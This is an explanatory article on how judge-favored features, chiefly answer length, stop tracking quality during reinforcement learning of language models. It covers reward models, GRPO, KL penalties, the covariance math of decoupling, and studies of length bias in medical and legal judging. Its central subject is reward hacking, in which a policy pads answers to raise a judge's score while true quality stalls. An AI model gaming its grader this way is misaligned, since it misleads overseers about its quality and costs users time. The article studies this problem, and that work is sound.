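# When judge-favored response features stop tracking quality during reinforcement learning

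## How a judge trains a language model, and what decoupling means

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. In mathematics or programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is right. No program can do that for medical advice, an essay or an explanation of a research field, so developers use a *judge*, a model that reads the prompt and the answer and returns a number. Reinforcement learning then gradually changes the language model so that its answers receive higher numbers. When the judge's grading is based on human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

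Judges tend to give higher scores to answers with certain visible properties, such as length and detail, which are called *judge-favored features*. Early in training, these features often go with quality, since a one-line reply to a medical question may well leave out something the patient needs. Later they can stop tracking quality, which is called *decoupling*. For example, answers can keep getting longer after they have stopped getting better, or while they get worse.

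### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Reinforcement learning rarely starts with a model trained only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a typical order: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

In each step of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 answers per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses 64. The judge scores each answer. The training program then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is how far its score is above or below the policy's typical score for that prompt. It adjusts the policy's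 weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, of 120, 180, 210 and 340 words, and the judge scores them 5, 6, 6 and 7. One common method subtracts the group's mean (6) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.71), which gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the 340-word answer more probable and the 120-word answer less probable. The calculation uses only the scores, so the update is the same whether the longest answer's extra words contain a needed warning or padding.

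The subtraction also removes any points the judge adds equally to all four answers, so those points do no harm here. But a judge that adds a point only to long answers trains the policy to write long ones.

A run repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the developers save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, at intervals. The choice of which checkpoint to keep can matter a good deal. The Olmo developers released one model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as a new version. The later version scores higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (68.1 against 47.6), but lower on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers (69.1 against 74.2).

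### Where the score comes from

The *training judge* is whatever supplies the score that the policy learns to raise. Researchers also call it the proxy. It comes in three main kinds.

The oldest in common use is the *reward model*, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of the next word. Developers fit it to preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

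P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time on about 33,000 prompts, and each pair in a ranking counted as one comparison. If labelers often chose the longer answer, scoring longer answers higher helps the reward model predict their choices, whether or not length was their reason.

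A general-purpose language model can also grade answers directly, without any fitting. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked one to rate each answer from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings by the probability the model gave to each, and used the rescaled result as the reward. They did this partly because a reward model goes "stale". It has learned from the starting model's answers, and the policy soon writes answers unlike those. The judge's scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. A prompt printed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) asks for one overall score from 0 to 9. It puts faithfulness to the instruction first, then lists other considerations that include helpfulness, accuracy and "level of detail", so detail is part of what it asks the judge to reward. The same prompt tells the judge that an answer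 should contain no more than the user requested. Newer judges of this kind may reason at length before they score, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes one that can grade a single answer, compare two or rank a list.

The third kind of judge is a language model that applies a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with reference answers as a guide. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

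r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each type, an answer that misses only the optional point earns 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. Adding a sentence that covers that point raises the reward to 1, and the extra length does not lower the reward if no criterion rewards brevity. In a variant that did better in their tests, the judge reads the whole rubric but gives one overall rating.

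### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three training methods recur in this literature.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO. PPO usually trains a second network to predict an answer's reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. PPO also "clips" each update, so once a token's probability has risen or fallen by, say, 20 percent from its value before the update, moving it further in the rewarded direction brings no more gain.

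Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the second network, which is about as large as the policy. It instead compares each answer's score with the average for the group of answers to the same prompt, as in the example with four answers above. GRPO is the most common choice among the methods tabulated in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026).

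Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate judge and generates no new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can be trained directly on a fixed set of preference pairs by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model's. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, but it has the same goal as RLHF, and the policy still learns any biases in the preference labels.

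### KL distance and the KL penalty

Training moves the policy away from the model it started as. Researchers usually measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL distance*. To estimate it, they sample answers from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, and average these values. The KL distance is zero when the two models are identical. A value of 2 means that the policy's answers are typically e², or about 7.4, times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Researchers often plot results against KL distance instead of training steps, because a step can move one policy much further than another.

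Many training runs charge the policy for this movement. The quantity they maximize is

average score − β × KL distance

where β sets the price. The practice is old by the standards of the field: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used it to keep the policy near its starting point. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and the penalty holds the policy close to them. It also keeps the answers varied. Clipping in PPO and GRPO limits how far a single update reaches, whereas the KL penalty acts on the total distance since the start.

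The penalty slows the effect of a judge's preferences on the policy but doesn't remove it. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues use this known result to derive DPO. If β is 0.04 and one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^2.5, or about twelve. Real runs stop short of that optimum, but the calculation illustrates how a judge's slight preference for length can turn into a large change in the policy. Some recent runs drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so "to encourage exploration", though its reward is the correctness of a mathematical answer rather than a judge's preference.

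### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The *training score* is the score the training judge gives the policy's answers. The training program computes it at every step and updates the policy to raise it.

The *held-out score* comes from a judge that grades checkpoints but never supplies reward. This judge is often a stronger, more expensive model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against a cheap judge because it had to grade every answer at every step, and used a judge that cost twenty times as much only once every 20 steps. Some experiments define the held-out judge's scores as the truth, usually because that judge also labeled the data used to train the training judge. Strictly speaking, a *gold judge* is a held-out judge whose scores are defined as the truth in this way. Yang and colleagues also call their stronger judge "gold", but they state that it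 is not ground truth.

*True quality* is how good an answer is for the person who asked. Nobody observes it directly, so human ratings, held-out judges and benchmark scores are all estimates of it, with errors of their own.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation between score and quality as a sum:

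judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking here means that the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Length can affect both terms. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) acknowledges that a longer answer may inform the reader better. The judge may also score it higher for reasons unrelated to information. The policy is rewarded for the sum of the two terms, so the reward alone doesn't show which one increased.

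### Decoupling in a small example

The numbers below are invented. They follow one run through five checkpoints, with both judges scoring on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training step | Mean length (words) | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 52 | 50 |
| 100 | 240 | 63 | 58 |
| 200 | 310 | 71 | 62 |
| 300 | 390 | 77 | 62 |
| 400 | 470 | 81 | 57 |

Up to step 200, everything rises together. A reader who saw only those rows would reasonably conclude that longer answers were better.

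Between steps 200 and 300, the answers grow by 80 words and the held-out score stays at 62. This is the mildest form of decoupling, in which the feature grows and quality stalls. The extra words waste the reader's time, but the rest of the answer is no worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found the same pattern in DPO, where models wrote ever longer answers even though their win rate had stopped improving.

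Between steps 300 and 400, *the feature grows and quality falls*. Responses get another 80 words longer, and the held-out score drops by five points. Added length can lower quality by introducing false claims or burying the useful part. The drop can also have a different cause, if something else in the policy is getting worse at the same time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that fits this pattern. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model it had started from. The criteria that improved most in training were associated with longer answers that contained more claims, a link the paper presents as a correlation.

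The remaining form does not appear in the table because it concerns differences among answers at a single checkpoint. Suppose that at step 100 the longer half of the answers to each prompt averages 60 on the held-out score and the shorter half averages 56. At step 300 the longer half averages 61 and the shorter half 63, so the longer answers at that checkpoint are no longer the better ones. The row averages, 58 and 62, don't show this change. Average quality can also fall from one checkpoint to the next while the longer answers at each checkpoint remain the better ones.

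Comparing answers from the same checkpoint has an advantage over comparing checkpoints, because the answers all come from the same policy and so other changes made by training can't explain the differences between them. It is also close to the comparison GRPO makes within a group of answers. If the training judge still ranks the longer answers in a group higher after they have stopped being better, the next update will make answers longer but not better.

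The *decoupling point* is the training step at which decoupling begins. The step depends on the definition used. In the table, it is step 200 if decoupling begins when the held-out score first reaches its maximum, and step 400 if it begins when the score has fallen at least three points below that maximum. *Overoptimization* is continuing to train after higher training scores stop meaning better answers.

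### Why the training score cannot show it

The training score rises in every row of the table. Each update pushes it up, whether the policy is learning to help people or to please the judge. Quality follows the score for a while and then stops tracking it because of how the judge-favored feature and quality vary together among the answers the policy currently writes.

Real runs look much the same. Mahmoud and colleagues trained four policies, two with a weak judge and two with a strong one, and evaluated them every 25 steps. In all four runs, the training score was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. But in the weak-judge runs, the score from a held-out panel of three stronger models peaked in mid-training. Choosing the checkpoint with the best training score in those runs would have meant keeping a policy from well past the panel's peak.

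A second, held-out judge helps even if it is biased. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, so it cannot make the held-out curve fall while the training curve rises. Curves moving in opposite directions are therefore much stronger evidence of decoupling than a large gap between the two judges' scores. This argument doesn't cover errors that change as the policy's style changes. For instance, a held-out judge that marks down very long answers regardless of content could also produce a falling curve. Diverging curves also don't show which feature is responsible, so identifying it requires measuring length or detail at the same checkpoints.

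## Why a feature can track quality early and stop later

If a policy's longer answers are also its better ones, rewarding length or quality increases both. But training changes which answers the policy writes, so the link between length and quality can weaken or reverse during a run.

### How fast the averages change

Without its noise term, the sum that Wang and colleagues use for a judge's score is

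R = q + B

where q is quality and B is the bonus for favored features. With s = 1/β, where β is the price on KL distance, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

π_s(y) = π_0(y) · e^(s·R(y)) / Z(s)

where π_0(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call this an exponential tilt. At s = 0 the policy is the starting model. A larger s stands for more training or a weaker penalty.

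The average of any feature f under this policy is

E[f] = Σ f(y) · π_0(y) · e^(s·R(y)) / Z(s)

where the sum runs over all possible answers to one prompt. Differentiating the exponential with respect to s brings down a factor of R, so the numerator contributes E[f·R]. Z(s) grows at the relative rate E[R], so the quotient rule subtracts E[f]·E[R]. What remains is the covariance of the feature and the score among the answers the policy currently writes:

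dE[f]/ds = E[f·R] − E[f]·E[R] = Cov(f, R)

A covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher, and negative if they tend to score lower. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this relation to explain why training can make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the relation implies that the feature becomes more common early in training if answers with it score higher, on average, than answers without it. A rare feature spreads slowly at first because its variance is small, about 0.01 if 1 percent of answers have it, compared with 0.25 if half do.

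Putting q in place of f gives the rate for average quality:

dE[q]/ds = Cov(q, q + B) = Var(q) + Cov(q, B)

The variance of quality always pushes average quality up, because the judge's score includes quality and so favors better answers. The covariance between quality and the bonus adds to this push when the favored features go with quality and works against it when they don't. The average score changes at the rate Var(R), which is never negative, so the training score rises in both cases. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the matching condition for the two to diverge. When the covariance between true value and the score is zero or negative, true value stalls or falls while the training score rises.

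### Zero correlation comes before the fall

Now let the bonus depend on one feature, so that B = c·f, with c points of score for each unit of the feature. The rates become

dE[f]/ds = Cov(f, q) + c·Var(f)

dE[q]/ds = Var(q) + c·Cov(f, q)

While the feature and quality are positively correlated, an increase in one promotes an increase in the other. This may be why policies in Wang and colleagues' experiments were quicker to exploit biases that correlated with task success early on.

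When the correlation reaches zero, the feature keeps growing at the rate c·Var(f). Quality is still growing too, at the rate Var(q). It starts to fall only once the correlation drops below

−(standard deviation of q) / (standard deviation of B)

If answers typically differ by 1 point in quality and 2 points in bonus, that threshold is −0.5. If the bonus varies less than quality, the threshold is below −1, the lowest possible correlation, so average quality cannot fall. A correlation of zero is therefore only a warning that average quality may fall. The time between this warning and a fall shrinks as training succeeds. Once the policy answers nearly every prompt well, quality hardly differs between answers, and a slightly negative correlation is enough to lower the average.

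Real training follows the tilt only roughly. For pass/fail rewards, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that natural policy gradient, an idealized method, follows it exactly, with s proportional to training time. GRPO deviates from the tilt because it rescales the advantages. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and DPO with the ideal tilt on a summarization task and a safety task. All three gained substantially less reward than the tilt allows at every KL distance tested. The formulas therefore predict the direction of change better than its speed.

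The same paper shows how to forecast the ideal curve before training. The tilt multiplies the probability of each of the starting model's answers by some factor, and the total change in average quality equals the covariance between that factor and quality across those answers. Developers could therefore sample answers from the starting model, score them with both the training judge and a held-out judge, and estimate the held-out score at any s. The estimate becomes less reliable as s grows, because a few high-scoring answers come to dominate it.

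### A worked length curve

The following example is invented. Suppose quality depends only on length L, in tokens:

q(L) = 10(1 − e^(−L/150)) − 0.01L

The part in brackets is the value of the content, which approaches 10 points as the answer becomes complete. The last term subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens for the reader's time. The judge adds 1.5 points per 100 tokens, so R = q + 0.015L.

| Length (tokens) | Quality q | Judge's score R | Slope of q (points per 100 tokens) |
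|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 5.4 | +2.4 |
| 200 | 5.4 | 8.4 | +0.8 |
| 285 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 5.3 | 11.3 | −0.5 |
| 600 | 3.8 | 12.8 | −0.9 |

A 600-token answer is about as good as a 100-token one, yet it scores more than twice as high. The bonus for length is larger than the loss from taking more of the reader's time, so R rises at every length and the policy is always rewarded for writing more.

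The slope of quality on length is

q′(L) = (1/15)·e^(−L/150) − 0.01

Quality rises with length up to about 285 tokens and falls beyond that. Longer answers are therefore better at a checkpoint where answers average 150 tokens but worse at one where they average 400, even though the judge's preference for length has not changed.

In this example the correlation reaches zero exactly when quality peaks, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The reason is that nothing but length varies. If the answers at a checkpoint differ only slightly in length, then Var(q) is about q′²·Var(L) and Cov(q, B) is about 0.015·q′·Var(L). Average quality then changes at the rate

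q′ · (q′ + 0.015) · Var(L)

The bracket is always positive, so quality rises while q′ is positive and falls once q′ is negative. When q′ is zero, all answers near that length are equally good, so Var(q) is also zero and quality stops rising.

Real answers of the same length also differ in accuracy and clarity. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and are unrelated to length, and that lengths at each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 40 tokens. Training then keeps selecting for accuracy and clarity after added length stops helping. The correlation still reaches zero near 285 tokens, but average quality peaks when answers average about 316. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points or more, quality never falls, because the gains from better answers at each length are always at least as large as the losses from added length.

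*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways average quality can change as optimization gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under the paper's theorem, whose conditions cover exponential tilts, any bounded measure of quality changes direction at most once on average. This seems too broad, because if quality rises, falls and rises again along the score scale, average quality can do the same as a policy moves steadily up the scale. If quality has a single peak, as in the curve above, its average can change direction at most once.

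### Diminishing returns to added content

Length stops tracking quality in the example because each added token adds less to quality than the one before. Similarly, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that a model's biographies became less accurate as they got longer. The share of correct statements was 94.5 percent at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at about 500.

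These averages understate how much less accurate the added statements were. If the number of statements grows in proportion to length, about 10 percent of those beyond the first 100 words were wrong, compared with 5.5 percent of those within them. About nine in ten of the added statements were still correct, so the errors alone don't necessarily make the longer biography worse. That depends on how much an error harms the reader and whether the extra facts were worth reading. A judge that gives credit for each correct statement and ignores the reader's time will keep favoring the longer version.

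### Answers unlike those the judge learned from

The reward model can learn a length bonus even if the people who labeled the data had no preference for longer answers. On the same length curve, quality rises from 2.3 at 50 tokens to 5.4 at 200. A reward model trained only on answers in that range could fit a straight line through those two points and be roughly right within the range. At 600 tokens, it would predict a quality of about 13.4, when the true value is 3.8. The policy can reach those lengths because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

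Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyze the general problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training fits the reward model to human preferences on the starting model's answers. If the reward model can't represent those preferences perfectly, the best fit on those answers is usually not the best fit on the current policy's answers. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting model don't fix this. In a small simulation with a two-dimensional action in place of text, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples soon dropped, and the true reward improved at first and then got worse.

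Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during the run on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write. They tested it on summarization, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. A 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time with this method, compared with 62.9 percent with ordinary PPO.

But only part of that gain comes from a more accurate judge. The method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy instead of the starting model, which lets the policy move further. In a separate comparison with a single run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7. The language-model experiments also flattened the weights until they were nearly equal, so retraining made only a mild correction. The experiment supports the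 idea that judges go out of date, but retraining accounts for only about 4 of the 12 points gained.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

A judge can be accurate on most answers and still steer the policy toward poor ones, because the tilt gives the most weight to the answers with the highest scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) works out how much the location of the errors matters. In its model, the quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The judge may put answers in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the KL distance depends only on β, whichever answers the judge gets wrong. Average quality after the tilt is a weighted average in which an answer with score u has weight e^(u/β).

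The top tenth of answers by score receives 15 percent of the probability at β = 1 and 63 percent at β = 0.1. So errors in that tenth matter little at first and a great deal later.

Consider a judge that ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. By their formula, average quality rises from 0.50 at the start to about 0.63 when the penalty weight β is 0.2. It falls back to 0.60 at β = 0.1 and approaches 0.50 as β approaches zero, because the judge's favorite answer is of middling quality. A judge that instead reverses the worse half and ranks the better half correctly makes just as many errors, but average quality reaches 0.90 at β = 0.1, practically the same as with a perfect judge.

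In this model the score depends on quality alone, with no separate bonus for length, and quality can still rise and then fall. Adding a bonus makes errors more likely among the highest-scoring answers, because answers with a large bonus are overrepresented there. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting loss depends on e^(error/β), where the error is the judge's score minus the true reward, so the same overestimate does more damage when the penalty β is weaker.

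Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini graded answers against them. In long runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early, then declined both in GPT-4.1's comparisons and on benchmarks with rubrics written by human experts. The decline came later when GPT-4.1 had revised the rubrics to separate several pairs of very good, varied answers.

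They then checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The initial rubrics agreed on 66.2 percent of pairs from the untrained base model and 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger model. The second figure is below half because ties counted as errors, so the rubrics may often have failed to separate two good answers without preferring the worse one. In a tie, the rubric gives the policy no information about quality, and any small preference in how the grader reads the criteria can decide the reward.

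Revising the rubrics raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to between 42 and 49 percent, but higher agreement didn't always come with better training results. Rubrics revised with four varied pairs produced the best policies, yet had slightly lower agreement on the stronger model's pairs (47.9 percent) than rubrics revised with four less varied pairs (49.2 percent).

The top-scoring answers also change during a run. *CARE* (2026) argues that rubrics revised before training therefore cannot stay accurate. Its method compares the policy's current top-scoring answer with a trusted reference answer and turns the difference into a new or revised criterion.

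### Length growth that the judge does not cause

Answers can also get longer because of how the training program averages its loss, the quantity each update reduces. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, which divides an answer's advantage by its length. If two answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 400, each token in the short answer receives −0.01 and each token in the long one −0.0025. The update therefore discourages the long answer less per token, although the judge rated both equally bad. Among answers with a positive advantage, the same division favors short ones.

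Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no bonus for length. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward's growth slowed. With a version that removed the division by length, answers grew less, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter. This version also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. They found the same division by length in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, so using PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem.

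*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones in a GRPO run. This alone is weaker evidence, because hard problems can lead to answers that are both longer and more often wrong. The paper also describes DAPO, a common alternative that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally regardless of the answer's length.

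The loss can push length in either direction. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a model on images and text with each of two losses, keeping everything else the same. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With GSPO, answers shrank on one set of problems but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics, where longer reasoning was more likely to earn the reward. They consider the length effect in GRPO fairly minor, because updates from good and bad answers roughly balance. Liu, Chen and colleagues give it more weight, arguing that it partly explains growth that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

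In a run with a judge, both the judge and the loss can make answers longer, and the covariance formula helps to separate the two effects. Growth caused by the judge requires a positive Cov(L, R), meaning the judge scores longer answers higher than shorter ones to the same prompt. If answers keep getting longer at checkpoints where that covariance is near zero, the loss is a likely cause. Repeating the run with the same judge and a loss that doesn't divide by each answer's length would test this.

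## Whether longer, more detailed answers are better or only judged better

Longer answers may deserve the higher scores a judge gives them. In the sum R = q + B, those higher scores can come from quality (q), from the bonus for favored features (B), or from both.

### The case that longer answers are better

Many questions need more than one fact. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together also needs to know which symptoms should send them to a doctor, and covering both takes more words. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *JudgmentBench* about legal work, where quality often depends on edge cases and careful reasoning that take space to explain. Added text introduces some errors, but about nine in ten of the added statements in the biographies discussed above were correct.

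Experts sometimes choose longer answers too. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 169 choices between research answers from the ResearchQA dataset. The 31 PhD-level annotators could look up the cited sources. They were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in its length relative to the other answer, with citations and new content held constant. All 169 pairs came from the same two models, so if one of them usually wrote more, part of this effect may be a preference for that model for other reasons.

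### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an explanation of why longer answers win comparisons. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on a sum of two parts:

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It reflects properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, given the instruction, measured as conditional entropy (roughly how much the text adds that a reader could not have predicted). It usually grows with length, but repeating a paragraph adds almost none.

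They tested the two parts separately on 805 instructions. A 2023 version of GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged them, comparing each altered answer with its ordinary one. Altered answers that were no better or worse than the ordinary ones would win 50 percent of the time.

To test desirability, the researchers kept information mass as constant as they could. Some prompts asked GPT-4 to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, and another asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details. The researchers also tested the ordinary answer pasted three times in a row. All of these won less than half of their comparisons, while answers written to be logical won more than half. The pasted version is the clearest test of length, because it tripled the length without adding information.

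The prompts used to test information mass asked for either concise or detailed answers and did not mention desirability. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic won 70 percent of comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

These results suggest that the judge was responding to what the extra words contained. But both parts describe the judge's view of an answer, not its value to the person who asked. Any text that is hard to predict has high entropy, so an invented statistic can have as much entropy as a real one. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a related tendency called concreteness bias, in which judges favor citations, numbers and technical terms whether or not they are correct.

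Hu and colleagues don't treat every preference for information as legitimate. In one of their examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose a long discussion of context and nuance, while people chose a much shorter answer. They propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

### The case that they are only judged better

In medicine, language-model judges strongly favor longer answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then had the same models judge the answers. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight answers to the question.

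Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. The analysis compared answers to the same question evaluated by the same judge and adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so the result can't be explained by better models writing more. In simulated patient consultations, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.7 to 3.0 places better, depending on how many turns the judge saw.

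This is still only an association. Completeness was one of the five criteria, so a judge that applied the rubric correctly would often favor fuller answers. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so there is no independent check on whether the longer ones were better. Ansari and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which some judges gave high scores to long medical answers paired with unrelated questions. That result is harder to reconcile with the view that judges prefer longer answers because they are better.

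Human experts may also prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries made between medical answers, without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. The answers they preferred were systematically longer, but among about 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, the preferred answer was no more harmless than the rejected one in 46 percent of cases and no more accurate in 39 percent.

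Those figures consist mostly of ties. Clinicians rated the preferred answer as less harmless in only 4 percent of comparisons and as less accurate in 2 percent. When their harmlessness ratings differed, the preferred answer had the better rating about 93 percent of the time. The agreement may be partly artificial, because the same clinician chose and rated the answers, and a good overall impression could have influenced both.

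The study also tested how well groups of features predicted the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55. What Elhassan and colleagues call "surface" features reached 0.59, but that group combined length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which matter to doctors and patients. All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. The study is good evidence that winning a comparison doesn't make an answer safe, but weaker evidence that length was the reason for the win.

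Clinicians gave a failing harmlessness rating to about 50 percent of the longer answers and 23 percent of the shorter ones, but the longer answers may have come from harder cases. Length and quality can even be correlated in one direction across different questions or writers and in the opposite direction among answers to the same question.

Some researchers instead compare only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on a set of medical models, does this on 516 questions with language models as judges. Three of its models beat the models they started from on 75, 82 and 59 percent of all questions. When the two answers were similar in length, those rates fell to 60, 74 and 46 percent. In a comparison between another of its models and a rival medical model, the win rate fell only from 59 to 57 percent.

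Length therefore contributed to some of these wins but not others, and its share of the gains from RLHF also varies. But a lower win rate at equal length doesn't prove bias, because that comparison excludes questions where the longer answer won by covering something the shorter one missed.

### Reversing the lengths in JudgmentBench

A more direct test is to change the length of an answer and ask the same experts again. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this with 51 practicing lawyers, recruiting 11 from two large US law firms and 40 through a data company. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

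The 30 tasks represented the work of large commercial law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a first client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The study treats the requested level as the answer's quality and calls it *constructed quality*. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of producing differences in quality and considered this one realistic.

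The lawyers compared answers in pairs on some tasks and, on others, scored each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. In the paired comparisons, they preferred the answer constructed to be of higher quality 66.9 percent of the time. The rubric scores favored that answer only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance.

The answer constructed to be higher quality was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the paired comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A lawyer who always chose the better answer would therefore have made nearly the same choices as one who always chose the longer answer. The size of the length difference had no clear effect on these choices. Lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer 64 percent of the time when the difference was smallest and 66 percent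 when it was largest.

Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They left each excellent answer unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,600 words and the intermediate one 800, the rewrite's target length was 2,400 words. The instructions about quality stayed the same. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 comparisons, each using the reversed-length version of a pair they had judged before.

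| Comparison | Excellent answer preferred, original lengths | Excellent answer preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate (180) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good (120) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All (300) | 70.3% | 43.7% |

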